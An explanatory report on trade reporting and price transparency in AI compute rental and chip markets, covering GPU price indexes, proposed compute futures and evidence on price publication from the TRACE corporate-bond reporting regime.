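# Trade reporting and market transparency rules for compute rental and chip markets

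## How compute and chips are sold, and what trade reporting is

Trade reporting is a legal duty to send the details of an agreed deal to a regulator or data body, which may then publish some of them. Dealers in corporate bonds and swaps must report their trades, and American meat packers must report what they pay for cattle. The market in computing power for AI has grown without such rules. Companies mostly rent that power, or buy the chips, under private contracts, and few people outside a deal know its price.

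### Types of rental

In a compute rental, the customer pays to use hardware that usually stays in the seller's data centre. The hardware is mostly graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. Sellers quote prices per GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, even when the minimum rental is a thousand chips for a year. The most common reference chip is Nvidia's H100, now an older model. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell.

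Compute time that nobody rents can't be sold later. Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, compare idle compute with electricity, which is also wasted if nobody uses it. A seller therefore wants long contracts to pay for the hardware and a way to sell the remaining hours.

The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), distinguishes four ways of buying in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026):

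- On-demand: the customer takes chips at a posted rate and stops when it likes.
- Spot: the customer takes spare capacity that the seller can reclaim at short notice. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched this in 2009 as a bidding market and later dropped the bidding, according to the consultancy BCG.
- Reserved: the seller holds a stated number of chips for a stated term, and the customer pays whether or not it uses them.
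- Committed: the customer promises a minimum amount of spending or use over a period, normally for a lower rate. Cloud companies sell a mild version as a "savings plan". *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) proposes plans lasting weeks, days or even hours, to suit the budgets of small research groups.

The categories overlap. A five-year contract for a whole cluster is both a reservation and a commitment. Spot capacity is usually cheap but can become very expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay AWS $14 per GPU-hour for B200s on spot terms. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, sorts the market by contract length rather than by these categories.

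The short end of the compute rental market covers contracts of up to three months, including on-demand and spot rentals. Sellers there keep their prices fixed, sometimes for a long time, while the number of chips in use changes from day to day. Contracts in the middle of the market last from three months to a little over three years, and most large sellers want at least a year. Contracts at the long end last four or five years, and each covers a cluster that draws 50 or 100 megawatts or more. A cluster of 50 to 100 megawatts holds roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The customer often has a say in the storage, networking and other parts of the design, so these clusters can differ from one another.

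Prices for different kinds of GPU rental can move in opposite directions. In November 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

### Sellers and buyers

The biggest sellers are the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies. AWS had 26% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Those shares cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI. SpaceX, which began selling cloud services in 2026, had about 3%.

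Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Leading neoclouds include CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts total neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025.

Below them, the sellers are smaller and harder to count. Companies that bought GPUs for their own data centres list idle ones on online marketplaces. One marketplace, SF Compute, rents out clusters and gives renters the right to resell what they have rented. Zang and Andrade, writing from the point of view of a start-up in this field, describe markets in which individuals rent out devices that are free for a few hours.

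Compute capacity can be resold, so the same chips may be under two or three contracts at once, each with its own price. A hyperscaler will often sign a long contract with a neocloud and resell the capacity to an AI lab, one of the companies that develop large models. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue. SemiAnalysis also heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Resale is far from routine, though, and BCG finds that a buyer who has reserved too much capacity can usually do little except offer it back to the original seller.

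AI labs are the main buyers on the longest contracts. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments during 2026 at about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. Together they are about three times what all neoclouds earned in 2025, though the payments will presumably be spread over years. Smaller labs and AI product companies tend to sign for one to three years. Biotech firms and developers of self-driving cars also buy in bulk. Start-ups and research groups that cannot afford a long contract rent for short periods.

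Buyers and sellers negotiate most of these deals directly. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) describes the process: "A client explains what they’re looking for, and a vendor gives them a price." Until late 2025, neoclouds undercut one another to keep their chips in use. By March 2026, they had enough bargaining power to demand larger prepayments and longer terms, and to choose start dates that suited them.

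### How a chip reaches its owner

Every rental begins with somebody buying the hardware. Nvidia designs its chips and pays a manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them; other firms supply the memory. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers or whole racks and sell those to the company that will run them. Google now sells its own AI chip, the TPU, more directly, as complete systems to other data-centre operators.

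Each of these sales has its own private price, and the price at one step does not reliably predict the price at the next. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory costs jumped in early 2026, server makers raised AI server prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some buyers delayed or dropped their plans, which left fewer chips for rent and pushed rental prices up.

An owner can later sell its chips second-hand, but the resale price is hard to predict. New generations arrive about every two years, and BCG describes lenders guessing at the depreciation of the GPUs that secure their loans. Resale prices also depend on rental rates, since an old H100 is worth more when it can still earn a good hourly rate.

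### Listed prices, transaction prices and derivatives

A listed price is what a seller advertises, while a transaction price is what a buyer and seller agreed in an actual deal. In mid-October 2026 the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 per GPU-hour, while an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median comes from only 36 listings by 34 providers, and the two samples may well differ in other ways, so the 79-cent gap is at best a rough indication of the discount from listed prices. The gap is consistent with BCG's finding that prices on sellers' websites rarely match what large customers pay, and with SemiAnalysis's finding that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved.

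Listed prices also do not show how much revenue comes from each type of sale, as *Agora* (2025) points out after surveying the price lists of ten providers. A provider's website may list a dozen on-demand rates even though sales at those rates make up a small share of its revenue.

The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that most of the value in this market is in undisclosed bilateral contracts, which one seller and one buyer negotiate privately. As of early December 2026, there is no general public record of rental deals.

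Rentals and chip sales are both cash markets, meaning markets in the thing itself. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else. The simplest kind is a future, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes as a tradable promise to buy or sell something later at a set price. CME Group, a large American exchange company, has designed futures on the rental prices of the H100 and the B200. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, and settles in cash against a price index, so no GPU changes hands. Suppose a start-up buys one contract at $2.50 per GPU-hour and the index stands at $3.00 when the contract expires. The start-up receives 50 cents for each of the 730 hours, or $365, which helps cover its higher rental bill. A company that rents chips out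 would take the other side to protect itself against a fall in rental prices.

CME had planned to start trading GPU rental futures on 5 October 2026, but Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval would not come in time. A CFTC review of two rental futures then ran until 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) had treated the October date as settled.

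The difference between the two kinds of market matters for trade reporting because a regulator could see every trade in a GPU future and still see none of the rentals whose prices determine the payout.

### The size of the market

Synergy Research Group estimated worldwide revenue from cloud infrastructure services at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier. It attributed about a third of that to AI-specific services, which works out to roughly $56 billion for the quarter, or more than $220 billion a year at the same pace. The method is to add up sellers' revenues. TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, a description of the research programme, mentions more than 120 providers and a breakdown of revenue by type of service.

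The total includes software platforms that run on the hardware, so it is too broad to measure rentals alone. It may also count some capacity twice, when a hyperscaler resells what it rents from a neocloud. It also goes out of date quickly. The previous quarter's figure, in Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), was almost $25 billion lower.

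Some much larger published figures measure other things. The CFTC cites a calculation by the economist Federico Bandi that all the AI computing hardware installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. That total includes chips that their owners use themselves, which produce no rentals to report. BCG's market figure of $360 billion for 2025 includes chips, rentals and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Of the three, Synergy's count is the closest to the money paid in rental deals.

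### Four kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least four arrangements, and a market can have any one of them without the others. An invented rental illustrates the differences. Harbour Biotech needs 64 H100s for a year, and Northgate, a neocloud, advertises them on demand at $3.50 per GPU-hour. After a week of calls, the two companies sign a one-year contract at $2.60, with a fifth paid in advance. The contract covers 560,640 GPU-hours (64 chips for 8,760 hours), so Harbour will pay about $1.46 million, which is about $500,000 less than at the advertised rate.

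Before the deal, anyone can see the $3.50 price on Northgate's web page. Harbour has also collected private quotes of $2.75 and $2.90 from two other neoclouds, so only Harbour knows all three offers. Traders on a stock exchange can see offers they can accept immediately, whereas Northgate may have no chips left at its advertised price. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out across every GPU type in early 2026.

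Now suppose the law requires a confidential report after the deal, which is the simplest form of post-trade reporting. The law makes Northgate the reporting party, so it is legally responsible for sending the details. Northgate sends both companies' names, the type and number of chips, the dates, the price and the prepayment to a trade repository, a body that stores such reports. The regulator can now compare Harbour's $2.60 with the prices in Northgate's other contracts and might notice, for example, that a company with a stake in Northgate pays $2.10 for the same thing. The next biotech firm to call Northgate can't see the confidential reports, so it still starts from $3.50.

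Under public dissemination, the repository publishes "64 H100s, one year, United States, $2.60", without names, and that firm can start bargaining at $2.60. Northgate's rivals also see the price, and might undercut it or conclude that nobody needs to go below it. Leaving out the names protects Harbour well enough, because many customers rent 64 chips, but it would do little for the buyer of 24,000, whom most people in the industry could guess. Rule-makers in other markets have addressed this problem by allowing delays before publication, called deferrals, and by masking the exact size of large deals. Reporting thresholds address a separate problem, the burden on small participants, by exempting firms or deals below a certain size.

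Publishing an average reveals much less. A price reporting agency, a private firm that gathers prices from traders, might report that the average one-year H100 contract that month was $2.45 an hour. Harbour would learn that it is paying 15 cents an hour above the average, or about $84,000 over the year. It would not learn whether the cause was better networking or poor negotiation, and Northgate's terms would stay private.

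A company can publish average prices without a law that requires anyone to report deals. At the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy launched 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips under its Platts brand and invited companies to send in details of their deals. Taking part is voluntary. The assessments cover only on-demand and interruptible rentals, so they would not cover a one-year contract like Harbour's.

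## What existing GPU price indexes show and miss

S&P joined at least four specialist publishers of GPU rental prices: Silicon Data, Ornn, Compute Desk and SemiAnalysis. Each publishes a price index, a figure that summarises many prices using a stated method. Some collect advertised rates, some collect signed deals, and one also runs a survey. All four have a financial interest in the market they measure.

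### How the four indexes work

In May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) launched an H100 price index, which it calls the first daily index. It used 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, converted to a standard configuration. The company has since added other chips and, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, an hourly index with about 100 sources. dxFeed, a data firm that works with Silicon Data, calls the inputs transactional data, but an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, describes tens of thousands of rental listings, with separate series for neoclouds and hyperscalers. If the guide is right, the index mostly summarises offers rather than transactions.

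Bloomberg and Refinitiv terminals carry Silicon Data's figures, so a trader can look them up more easily than a start-up can. WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* reports that two trading firms, DRW and Jump Trading, back the company. Newcomer describes it as a data business that does not broker rentals. But its chief executive, Carmen Li, also speaks for the marketplace Compute Exchange. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, she describes selling reserved capacity, forward contracts and second-hand servers there.

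Ornn's index is the first to rely only on completed transactions, with no advertised prices, according to a company statement reported in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). The index tracks spot prices, so it presumably excludes deals such as three-year reservations. In October 2025, Ornn announced that Hydra Host, which manages more than 30,000 GPUs, would supply data from its fleet (Ornn, 2025). Neither announcement gives the number of deals behind each published price. Customers get the figures through a subscription platform called Ornn Data (Ornn, 2026). Newcomer reports that Ornn also finds short-term capacity for start-ups, which makes it a broker in the market it measures.

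Compute Desk also collects private deals, and publishes separate figures by chip, region and type of contract. Transformer reports that Compute Desk adjusts the deals for hardware and location and also looks at sellers' asking prices. Brett Harrison, whose exchange Architect plans futures on the index, calls the result "smooth" and "averaged". Smoothing stops one odd deal from moving the index much, but it also delays the effect of a real change in prices. In June, Harrison (2026) announced a daily report based on Compute Desk's data, with Bloomberg codes for the series. Compute Desk invites buyers to contact it to compare their own price with the market.

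SemiAnalysis publishes two price series. For the first, it asks more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and other participants each month about the price of an H100 on a one-year contract. It checks the answers against transaction data and deals it has arranged itself, then publishes the middle half as a range. The second, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly average for the H100, A100 and B200. Software collects prices from clouds, marketplaces and other platforms, and SemiAnalysis blends in survey results for the H100. It gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds or marketplaces but does not publish the weights. Anyone can see the composites and the one-year H100 range online. Data on most other chips and contract lengths is available only to paying institutions.

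CF Benchmarks' draft for a fifth index, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), discloses much more. The draft, which the firm had not yet approved, names all 15 providers whose on-demand prices the index would use. The index would exclude hyperscalers and cap any one provider at 25% of the total weight. It would also drop a provider whose average price moves more than 33% between readings, until that provider's price is within 30% of the panel's median.

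That last rule would catch a typing error, but it would also remove some genuine price rises. If a provider raised its price from $2.50 to $3.60 while the median stayed at $2.60, the index would exclude the new price until other providers had raised theirs. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps but doesn't say how large a jump has to be.

### Why their prices differ

Few published figures cover the same chip in the same month. The closest matches come from spring 2026. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* gives the ones for private deals and listed rates.

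| Chip and period | What the figure measures | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis composite | $2.80 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, March 2026 | One-year contracts, survey range | $2.00–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, late May 2026 | Silicon Data neocloud index | $2.64 | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| H100, late May 2026 | Ornn index | $2.63 | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
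| B200, April 2026 | SemiAnalysis composite | $3.68 | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, April 2026 | Private deals | $3.82 | Compute Desk |
| B200, April 2026 | Listed neocloud rates | $5.24 | Compute Desk |

Silicon Data's and Ornn's H100 price indexes were a cent apart in late May, partly by chance. Ornn's had just climbed to about $3.20 and fallen back, while Silicon Data's had risen slowly. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites Ornn data in which the H100 price rose 63% in a month. For a company renting 64 H100s at a price tied to one of the two indexes, the choice of index would have changed its bill by more than $25,000 a month at the peak.

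The unofficial guide, which plainly favours Silicon Data, suggests that Ornn measures a narrower slice of the market. That is plausible, since a few unusual deals can skew the average of a small sample. But sellers change their advertised rates slowly, so an index of listings could also miss a real two-week spike. Nobody outside the two firms can tell which happened without seeing the deals. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, replied that different sources and methods will naturally disagree, which is fair but doesn't help a buyer choose between the indexes.

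Large customers can negotiate prices well below listed rates. Compute Desk's average for private B200 deals in April was 27% below the listed rate. For the newer B300, the average was 22% below, at $4.03 against a listed $5.20. SemiAnalysis's composite is much closer to the private deals than to the listed rates, even though it gives extra weight to expensive hyperscalers. One likely reason is that SemiAnalysis chooses sources whose prices move with the market over static price lists.

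Deal prices are also hard to interpret. Compute Desk found that the B300 and B200 had swapped places as the more expensive chip four times in two months. The B300 cost about 5% more on April averages and roughly 25% more on the latest reading. Compute Desk blames the swings on nobody knowing what anyone else paid. Its article also points to another possible cause, that averages change with the mix of deals that close. A week of long American contracts followed by a week of short European ones could change which chip looks more expensive, even if the price of any given contract stayed the same.

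The choice of sellers matters even more. The unofficial guide lists Silicon Data's H100 figure as about $2.60 for neoclouds and about $7.40 for hyperscalers. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers charge more because they mainly serve large enterprises. If a publisher moved a tenth of an index's weight from neoclouds to hyperscalers, the index would rise by about 48 cents even if no seller changed its price.

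The gap between prices for different contract lengths is the most revealing, because both figures come from the same firm. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's H100 composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of its one-year contract range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. The composite therefore missed one of the sharpest price rises in this market. On-demand H100s were also sold out from February, so it was hard to rent one at the composite price.

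The publishers disagree on whether long contracts are cheaper. In April 2026 Silicon Data (2026) launched estimated prices for rentals up to three years ahead. It reported that long contracts carried no meaningful discount to on-demand rates and sometimes cost more. In SemiAnalysis's figures, the midpoint of the one-year range was 40% below the composite in October 2025 and still 16% below it in March 2026. Since the discount was shrinking, the two firms may have been describing different stages of the same change.

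### What happens when listings go missing

An index can also be inaccurate because some prices never reach the publisher. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) tested this by deleting some prices from a fairly complete set and recalculating the index.

The prices came from a daily record of listings on Vast.ai, an online marketplace for GPU rentals. Wong used 381 days, from February 2025 to March 2026, and five chips: the H100, the older A100 and three gaming cards. The record sorts each day's offers for a chip into up to six groups, by machine size and whether the machine is in a data centre, and gives the median asking price for each group. Wong's reference price was the median of those group prices, weighted equally, on any day that had at least three. The formula never changed, so any error came from the missing data. Wong used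 the first 191 days to set up the methods and the last 190 to test them.

Wong removed quotes in four ways and repeated each deletion 200 or 500 times, for 5,800 simulated histories in all:

- At random, with a 5, 10, 20 or 30% chance of losing each quote.
- In outages of 1, 3, 7 or 14 days, which took out either the whole source or half the quotes.
- By type of group, for example the groups that had been cheapest earlier, or those with machines of eight or more GPUs.
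- By what was happening that day, so that a quote was more likely to vanish if it was high, if the price had just moved or if few GPUs were on offer.

The basic version published the index only on days when at least three groups remained and visible supply was at least 60% of the level expected from recent weeks. With repeated week-long outages of the whole source, the index came out on 77% of days and necessarily had no error on those days, because their data were complete. When Wong removed mostly cheap groups, the index came out on 86% of days but was wrong by an average of 7.74 log points, or about 8% (20 cents on a price of $2.50). Users can see an outage, but an index that has lost its cheapest sellers looks normal. Random losses caused an average error of 1.63 log points at a 5% loss and 6.35 at a 30% loss.

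Repeating the last published index value hardly helped when the cheap groups were missing, because that value was often already distorted. Keeping the last quote from each group for up to seven days and recalculating the median worked better, cutting the error from 7.56 log points to 0.86 in a separate set of runs. Wong also tried withholding the index on doubtful days. This made the published values slightly more accurate in all ten cases, but Wong's main measure penalizes blank days, and the penalty for the extra ones outweighed the gain every time. With a much lower penalty, withholding scored better in eight of the ten cases.

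The choice of formula also mattered. When Wong weighted the groups by GPU supply instead of equally, the error in one check fell from 5.31 log points to 2.13. All these numbers come from one marketplace and one 190-day period, and the deletions are simulated losses that may not resemble real ones.

Wong's study can't show whether an index of listings matches what customers pay, because its reference price also comes from listings. If every renter on Vast.ai had secretly negotiated 25% off, Wong's error figures would be the same. The discounts Compute Desk found are about three times the largest error in Wong's main results. It is also unclear why a listing disappears, since someone may have rented the machine, the owner may have withdrawn it, or the software may have failed to record it.

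Wong's repair carries forward the last price from a missing group, so it works only if the publisher received such a price within the past week. A publisher that has never received the price of a five-year contract has nothing to carry forward.

### The IOSCO principles

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has two sets of principles that could apply to GPU indexes. Under the set it wrote for agencies that report oil prices, an agency should publish its method, give completed deals priority over bids and offers, and manage conflicts of interest. An outside auditor must also review whether the agency follows its method and the principles. Firms in other commodities have adopted these principles, including Expana, which reports prices for food and animal feed and chose the accountancy firm BDO as its auditor (Expana, 2026).

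The other set dates from July 2013 and covers financial benchmarks. CC Data, which publishes cryptocurrency indexes, describes the set's nineteen principles as recommended practices for firms that run benchmarks or submit data to them. IOSCO recommends that firms running benchmarks disclose every year how far they comply with the principles.

Neither set of principles requires a neocloud to report a deal. They govern how publishers behave, and how firms behave once they choose to submit data, so a seller can keep its prices private by not submitting. An auditor can confirm that a publisher applied its formula correctly to the deals it received, but the audit provides little information about unreported deals.

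GPU index publishers have so far said little about IOSCO's standards. SemiAnalysis's method summary does not mention IOSCO, and neither do Compute Desk's article, Chowdhry's account of the Ornn index or Silicon Data's April 2026 announcement. CF Benchmarks' draft instead cites British benchmark law, which would require the company to oversee changes to the method. In August 2026 the CFTC was still asking the public whether anyone had audited or independently verified data on compute deals.

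### The case for leaving it to private indexes

In only about a year and a half, private publishers have gone from one daily H100 series to hourly indexes for several chips, without any legal duty on sellers to report. Publishers can add a new chip or drop a bad source without waiting for a regulator to change a rule. Hydra Host's agreement with Ornn shows that at least some sellers will share data voluntarily.

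Ornn (2026) argues from the history of oil and gas that markets produce benchmarks when they need them. Before the 1973 embargo, a few large companies set oil prices through private long-term contracts. Within a decade, crude oil futures were trading in New York. Liquefied natural gas also used to trade on secret 20-year contracts. New suppliers and buyers who wanted more flexibility then created a spot market, and public benchmarks followed.

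The gas example is the closest to compute, but it is only partly encouraging. By Ornn's account, the change took two decades and depended on buyers moving away from long contracts, whereas AI labs have been signing more of them. Ornn's third example is rare earth minerals, where a supply crisis led to stockpiles and new mines, but Ornn names no benchmark that resulted. Ornn also sells benchmarks, so it has a reason to expect them to succeed.

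The index publishers themselves describe gaps in the market's benchmarks and data. Ornn wrote in March 2026 that the GPU-hour had no "universally trusted transparent benchmark". SemiAnalysis says there are very few well-constructed indexes apart from its own. Compute Desk argues that more deals will only add noise until the market has published reference rates, standard contract terms and shared transaction data. Each statement also promotes the publisher's own business, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that existing indexes make a reporting rule unnecessary.

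The main objection to relying on private indexes is that they leave out the largest contracts. Transformer raises this objection to Compute Desk, whose prices come from independent neoclouds and not from the one-off deals of the biggest AI companies. Such an index could describe a small visible market accurately and miss the larger private one. Harrison replies that no futures market is perfect and that protection against some of the price risk is still worth having. That seems right as a defence of futures, but it has little bearing on whether a regulator or a smaller buyer should be able to see the missing deals.

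Ornn's public response to the regulators has also been about derivatives. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reports that the company wants the CFTC to apply existing commodity law flexibly while keeping that law's protections against manipulation.

SemiAnalysis surveys the contract market directly and works out an implied hourly price for some of the largest deals from their terms. Voluntary methods can therefore capture more of the market than posted rates do. The implied prices are estimates, though, and presumably depend on assumptions about how many chips a deal covers and what else the customer gets for the money. SemiAnalysis also chooses whom to survey, and those it asks can decline to answer.

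The evidence so far suggests that prices in the missing contracts often don't move with the visible ones, which makes the omission more important. One-year H100 contracts rose 38% while SemiAnalysis's composite stayed flat, and by Musk's account prices for small and large deployments also diverged. However, a cluster of 24,000 chips with custom networking is unusual, and its price may be a poor guide for anyone else. The existing indexes are probably adequate for a start-up that wants 64 GPUs for a month, but they are inadequate for a lender valuing a neocloud's five-year contracts or a regulator trying to find out whether a dominant seller gives some customers better prices.

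No publisher can show what share of the market its index covers, because nobody has a count of all rental deals. In its request, the CFTC asks what proportion of compute transactions take place at publicly disclosed prices, and whether a derivative should be allowed to settle on data that the agency may be unable to observe or verify. Private indexes weaken the case for compulsory reporting of short rentals, where buyers already have several prices to compare. They weaken it much less for long contracts, which make up most of the market by value.

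## Deciding what the reporting is for, with evidence from other markets

A rule-maker might want reports of compute deals to help buyers bargain, produce a sound reference price, catch abuse, or supply the government with statistics. Catching abuse and compiling statistics don't require publishing individual prices, but helping buyers bargain usually does. The evidence on whether publication lowers prices differs sharply between markets.

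### What each aim requires

A company negotiating a compute rental needs recent prices for similar rentals, but not the names of the companies that paid them. Offers it could accept immediately would help most, but few neoclouds' web pages list such offers. Published details of completed deals would be the next most useful, followed by an average price for the same chip and contract length.

A reference price is a published figure that other contracts rely on, such as the index used to calculate the payout on a GPU future. Its publisher needs data on many deals and a way to check it, but readers need only the published price. Under the CFTC's guidance, the price used to settle a future should be reliable, timely and publicly available. The agency's request for comment lists ways a compute seller might distort such a price: changing a posted rate, moving capacity onto or away from a marketplace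 whose deals feed the index, and holding back deals while the publisher is collecting prices.

A regulator needs names, ownership links and side terms to detect abuse, but all of these can stay confidential. The CFTC's preliminary view is that dominant firms may have enough pricing power to manipulate prices or favour some customers. Government statisticians can wait months for their data, but they also need names to avoid counting resold capacity twice.

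| Aim | Transparency it needs | Who needs the parties' names | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better bargaining | Firm offers before a deal, or published deals or averages after it | Nobody | Days or weeks |
| Reference price | A published average based on checked reports | The publisher | About a day |
| Detecting abuse | Confidential reports | The regulator | Days or weeks |
| Statistics | Confidential reports, published as totals | The statistics office | Months |

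One set of reports can serve several of these aims. To make corporate bond trading more transparent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for public prices, a database for regulators and a surveillance programme. Chile's government intended its petrol price website to help drivers find cheap petrol and to help its energy commission judge the market and forecast prices. A compute regulator could collect full reports and decide separately what to publish.

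In the United States, the stated policy interest is mainly in access to compute. The CFTC cites a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan to improve the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can obtain large amounts of it. These buyers also have the least bargaining power, so it is particularly important whether published prices would lower what they pay.

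### How American bond prices became public

Most of the evidence that published prices lower costs comes from American corporate bonds, which are loans to companies that investors can trade. An investor who wants to sell a bond usually asks a dealer for a quote, much as a biotech firm asks a neocloud for one. The dealer buys the bond, resells it at a higher price and keeps the difference. Before 2002, investors had little way of knowing whether a quote was fair.

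In July 2002 the body that regulates American securities dealers, now called FINRA, launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). Dealers had to report all trades in eligible bonds from the first day, but FINRA began publishing them in four phases. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, set out the schedule:

| Phase | Start | Bonds whose trades became public |
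|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2002 | Safer ("investment-grade") issues of at least $1 billion; with 50 riskier bonds from an older scheme, about 520 by the end of the year |
| 2 | March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or better, bringing the total to about 4,650 |
| 3A | October 2004 | 9,558 more, mostly small issues |
| 3B | February 2005 | 3,016 more, mostly riskier ("high-yield") bonds that rarely trade |

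FINRA went slowly because dealers objected. They argued that publishing trade prices would add little for the safest bonds, whose prices follow those of government debt, and warned that it would make dealers less willing to buy riskier ones. A dealer who takes a large block of a rarely traded bond may need days to resell it, and buyers who have seen what the dealer paid will offer less.

The phases also made TRACE unusually easy to study. FINRA had confidential reports on bonds whose prices were still private, so researchers could later compare those bonds with ones whose prices had just become public. If trading costs fell by 10 cents for the newly public bonds and by 4 cents for the others over the same months, researchers would attribute the 6-cent difference to publication. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

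### What publication did to trading costs

Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, studied the first phase. TRACE has no records from before its launch, so they used insurance companies' trades and estimated from price changes what the insurers had paid dealers. Those costs fell by about half for the bonds that TRACE covered. Asquith and colleagues report the saving as 0.049% to 0.079%, or $490 to $790 on a $1 million trade.

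Costs also fell by about 20% for bonds whose prices stayed private. Bessembinder and colleagues attribute this to a spillover, since investors can use the published price of one bond to judge a quote for a similar one. That is plausible, and they allowed for changes in interest-rate volatility and trading activity. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that bond trading was getting cheaper anyway, in which case publication reduced costs by less than half. They also found that large dealers lost market share, which would fit stronger competition.

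*Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007) used a complete record of trades between January 2003 and January 2005 to estimate transaction costs for every bond that traded more than nine times. Costs fell when TRACE began to publish a bond's prices, relative to three separate groups of bonds whose publication status had not changed. They fell at every trade size, although small trades remained the most expensive.

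The closest thing to an experiment was *Transparency and Liquidity* by Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007), which the regulator commissioned. As Asquith and colleagues describe it, the regulator began publishing trades in 120 bonds rated BBB in April 2003. The researchers paired each of the 90 actively traded bonds with a similar bond whose trades stayed private. Trading costs fell for the active bonds in every size group except the smallest. The study found no sign that costs fell for the 30 inactive bonds. Publication had no measurable effect on how much people traded.

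Asquith and colleagues had the best data, because FINRA later released its confidential records with a code for each dealer. They could follow a bond from the customer who sold it, through the dealer, to the next buyer, and measure the dealer's actual margin on each "round trip". Publication cut the cost of a round trip by 18.5% across the phases they studied, and by 22.9% for the high-yield bonds of Phase 3B. When both ends of the round trip were customers, the average cost was $2,562, and publication reduced it by $454.

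The estimated total saving was $605 million a year. That was small relative to the $4.4 trillion of corporate bonds Americans were trading each year, at about $1.40 per $10,000 traded.

Asquith and colleagues found that publication led to 11.7% fewer trades overall and 71.1% fewer in Phase 3B, though the total value of trading did not change significantly. Most of the lost trades were under $100,000, the small investors' trades that supporters of publication had expected to increase. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, had predicted "more trading, more market liquidity".

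It is hard to say whether those lost trades were a serious harm. Some investors may have chosen to hold their bonds. Dealers may also have stopped making offers for small, awkward lots. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (2008) suggests this, concluding that the quality and quantity of dealers' services fell along with their prices. If dealers did stop, the cost figures would also be too low, because researchers can measure the cost only of trades that took place.

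Bond issuers gained as well. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) associates TRACE with a 0.14 percentage point fall in the extra interest that companies pay on new bonds, compared with safe debt. On a $500 million bond, that saves $700,000 a year. But some information may have been lost. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) found that bond prices became a poorer guide to which companies would default. Investors have less reason to research a company if everybody can see and copy their trades.

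More recent European evidence supports the dealers on large trades. *Rethinking Transparency* (Meli, Todorova and Diaz, 2024) compared trades in the same bonds under British and EU reporting rules, which diverged after Brexit. Prompt publication narrowed the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices by about 5% for small trades and widened it by about 15% for large ones. Meli, Todorova and Diaz work for Barclays, a bank that deals in bonds and would benefit from slower publication, but their explanation makes sense. Holding bonds has become expensive for dealers, and exchange-traded funds already give investors a live guide to bond prices, so publishing each trade now adds less information but still makes a large block harder to resell.

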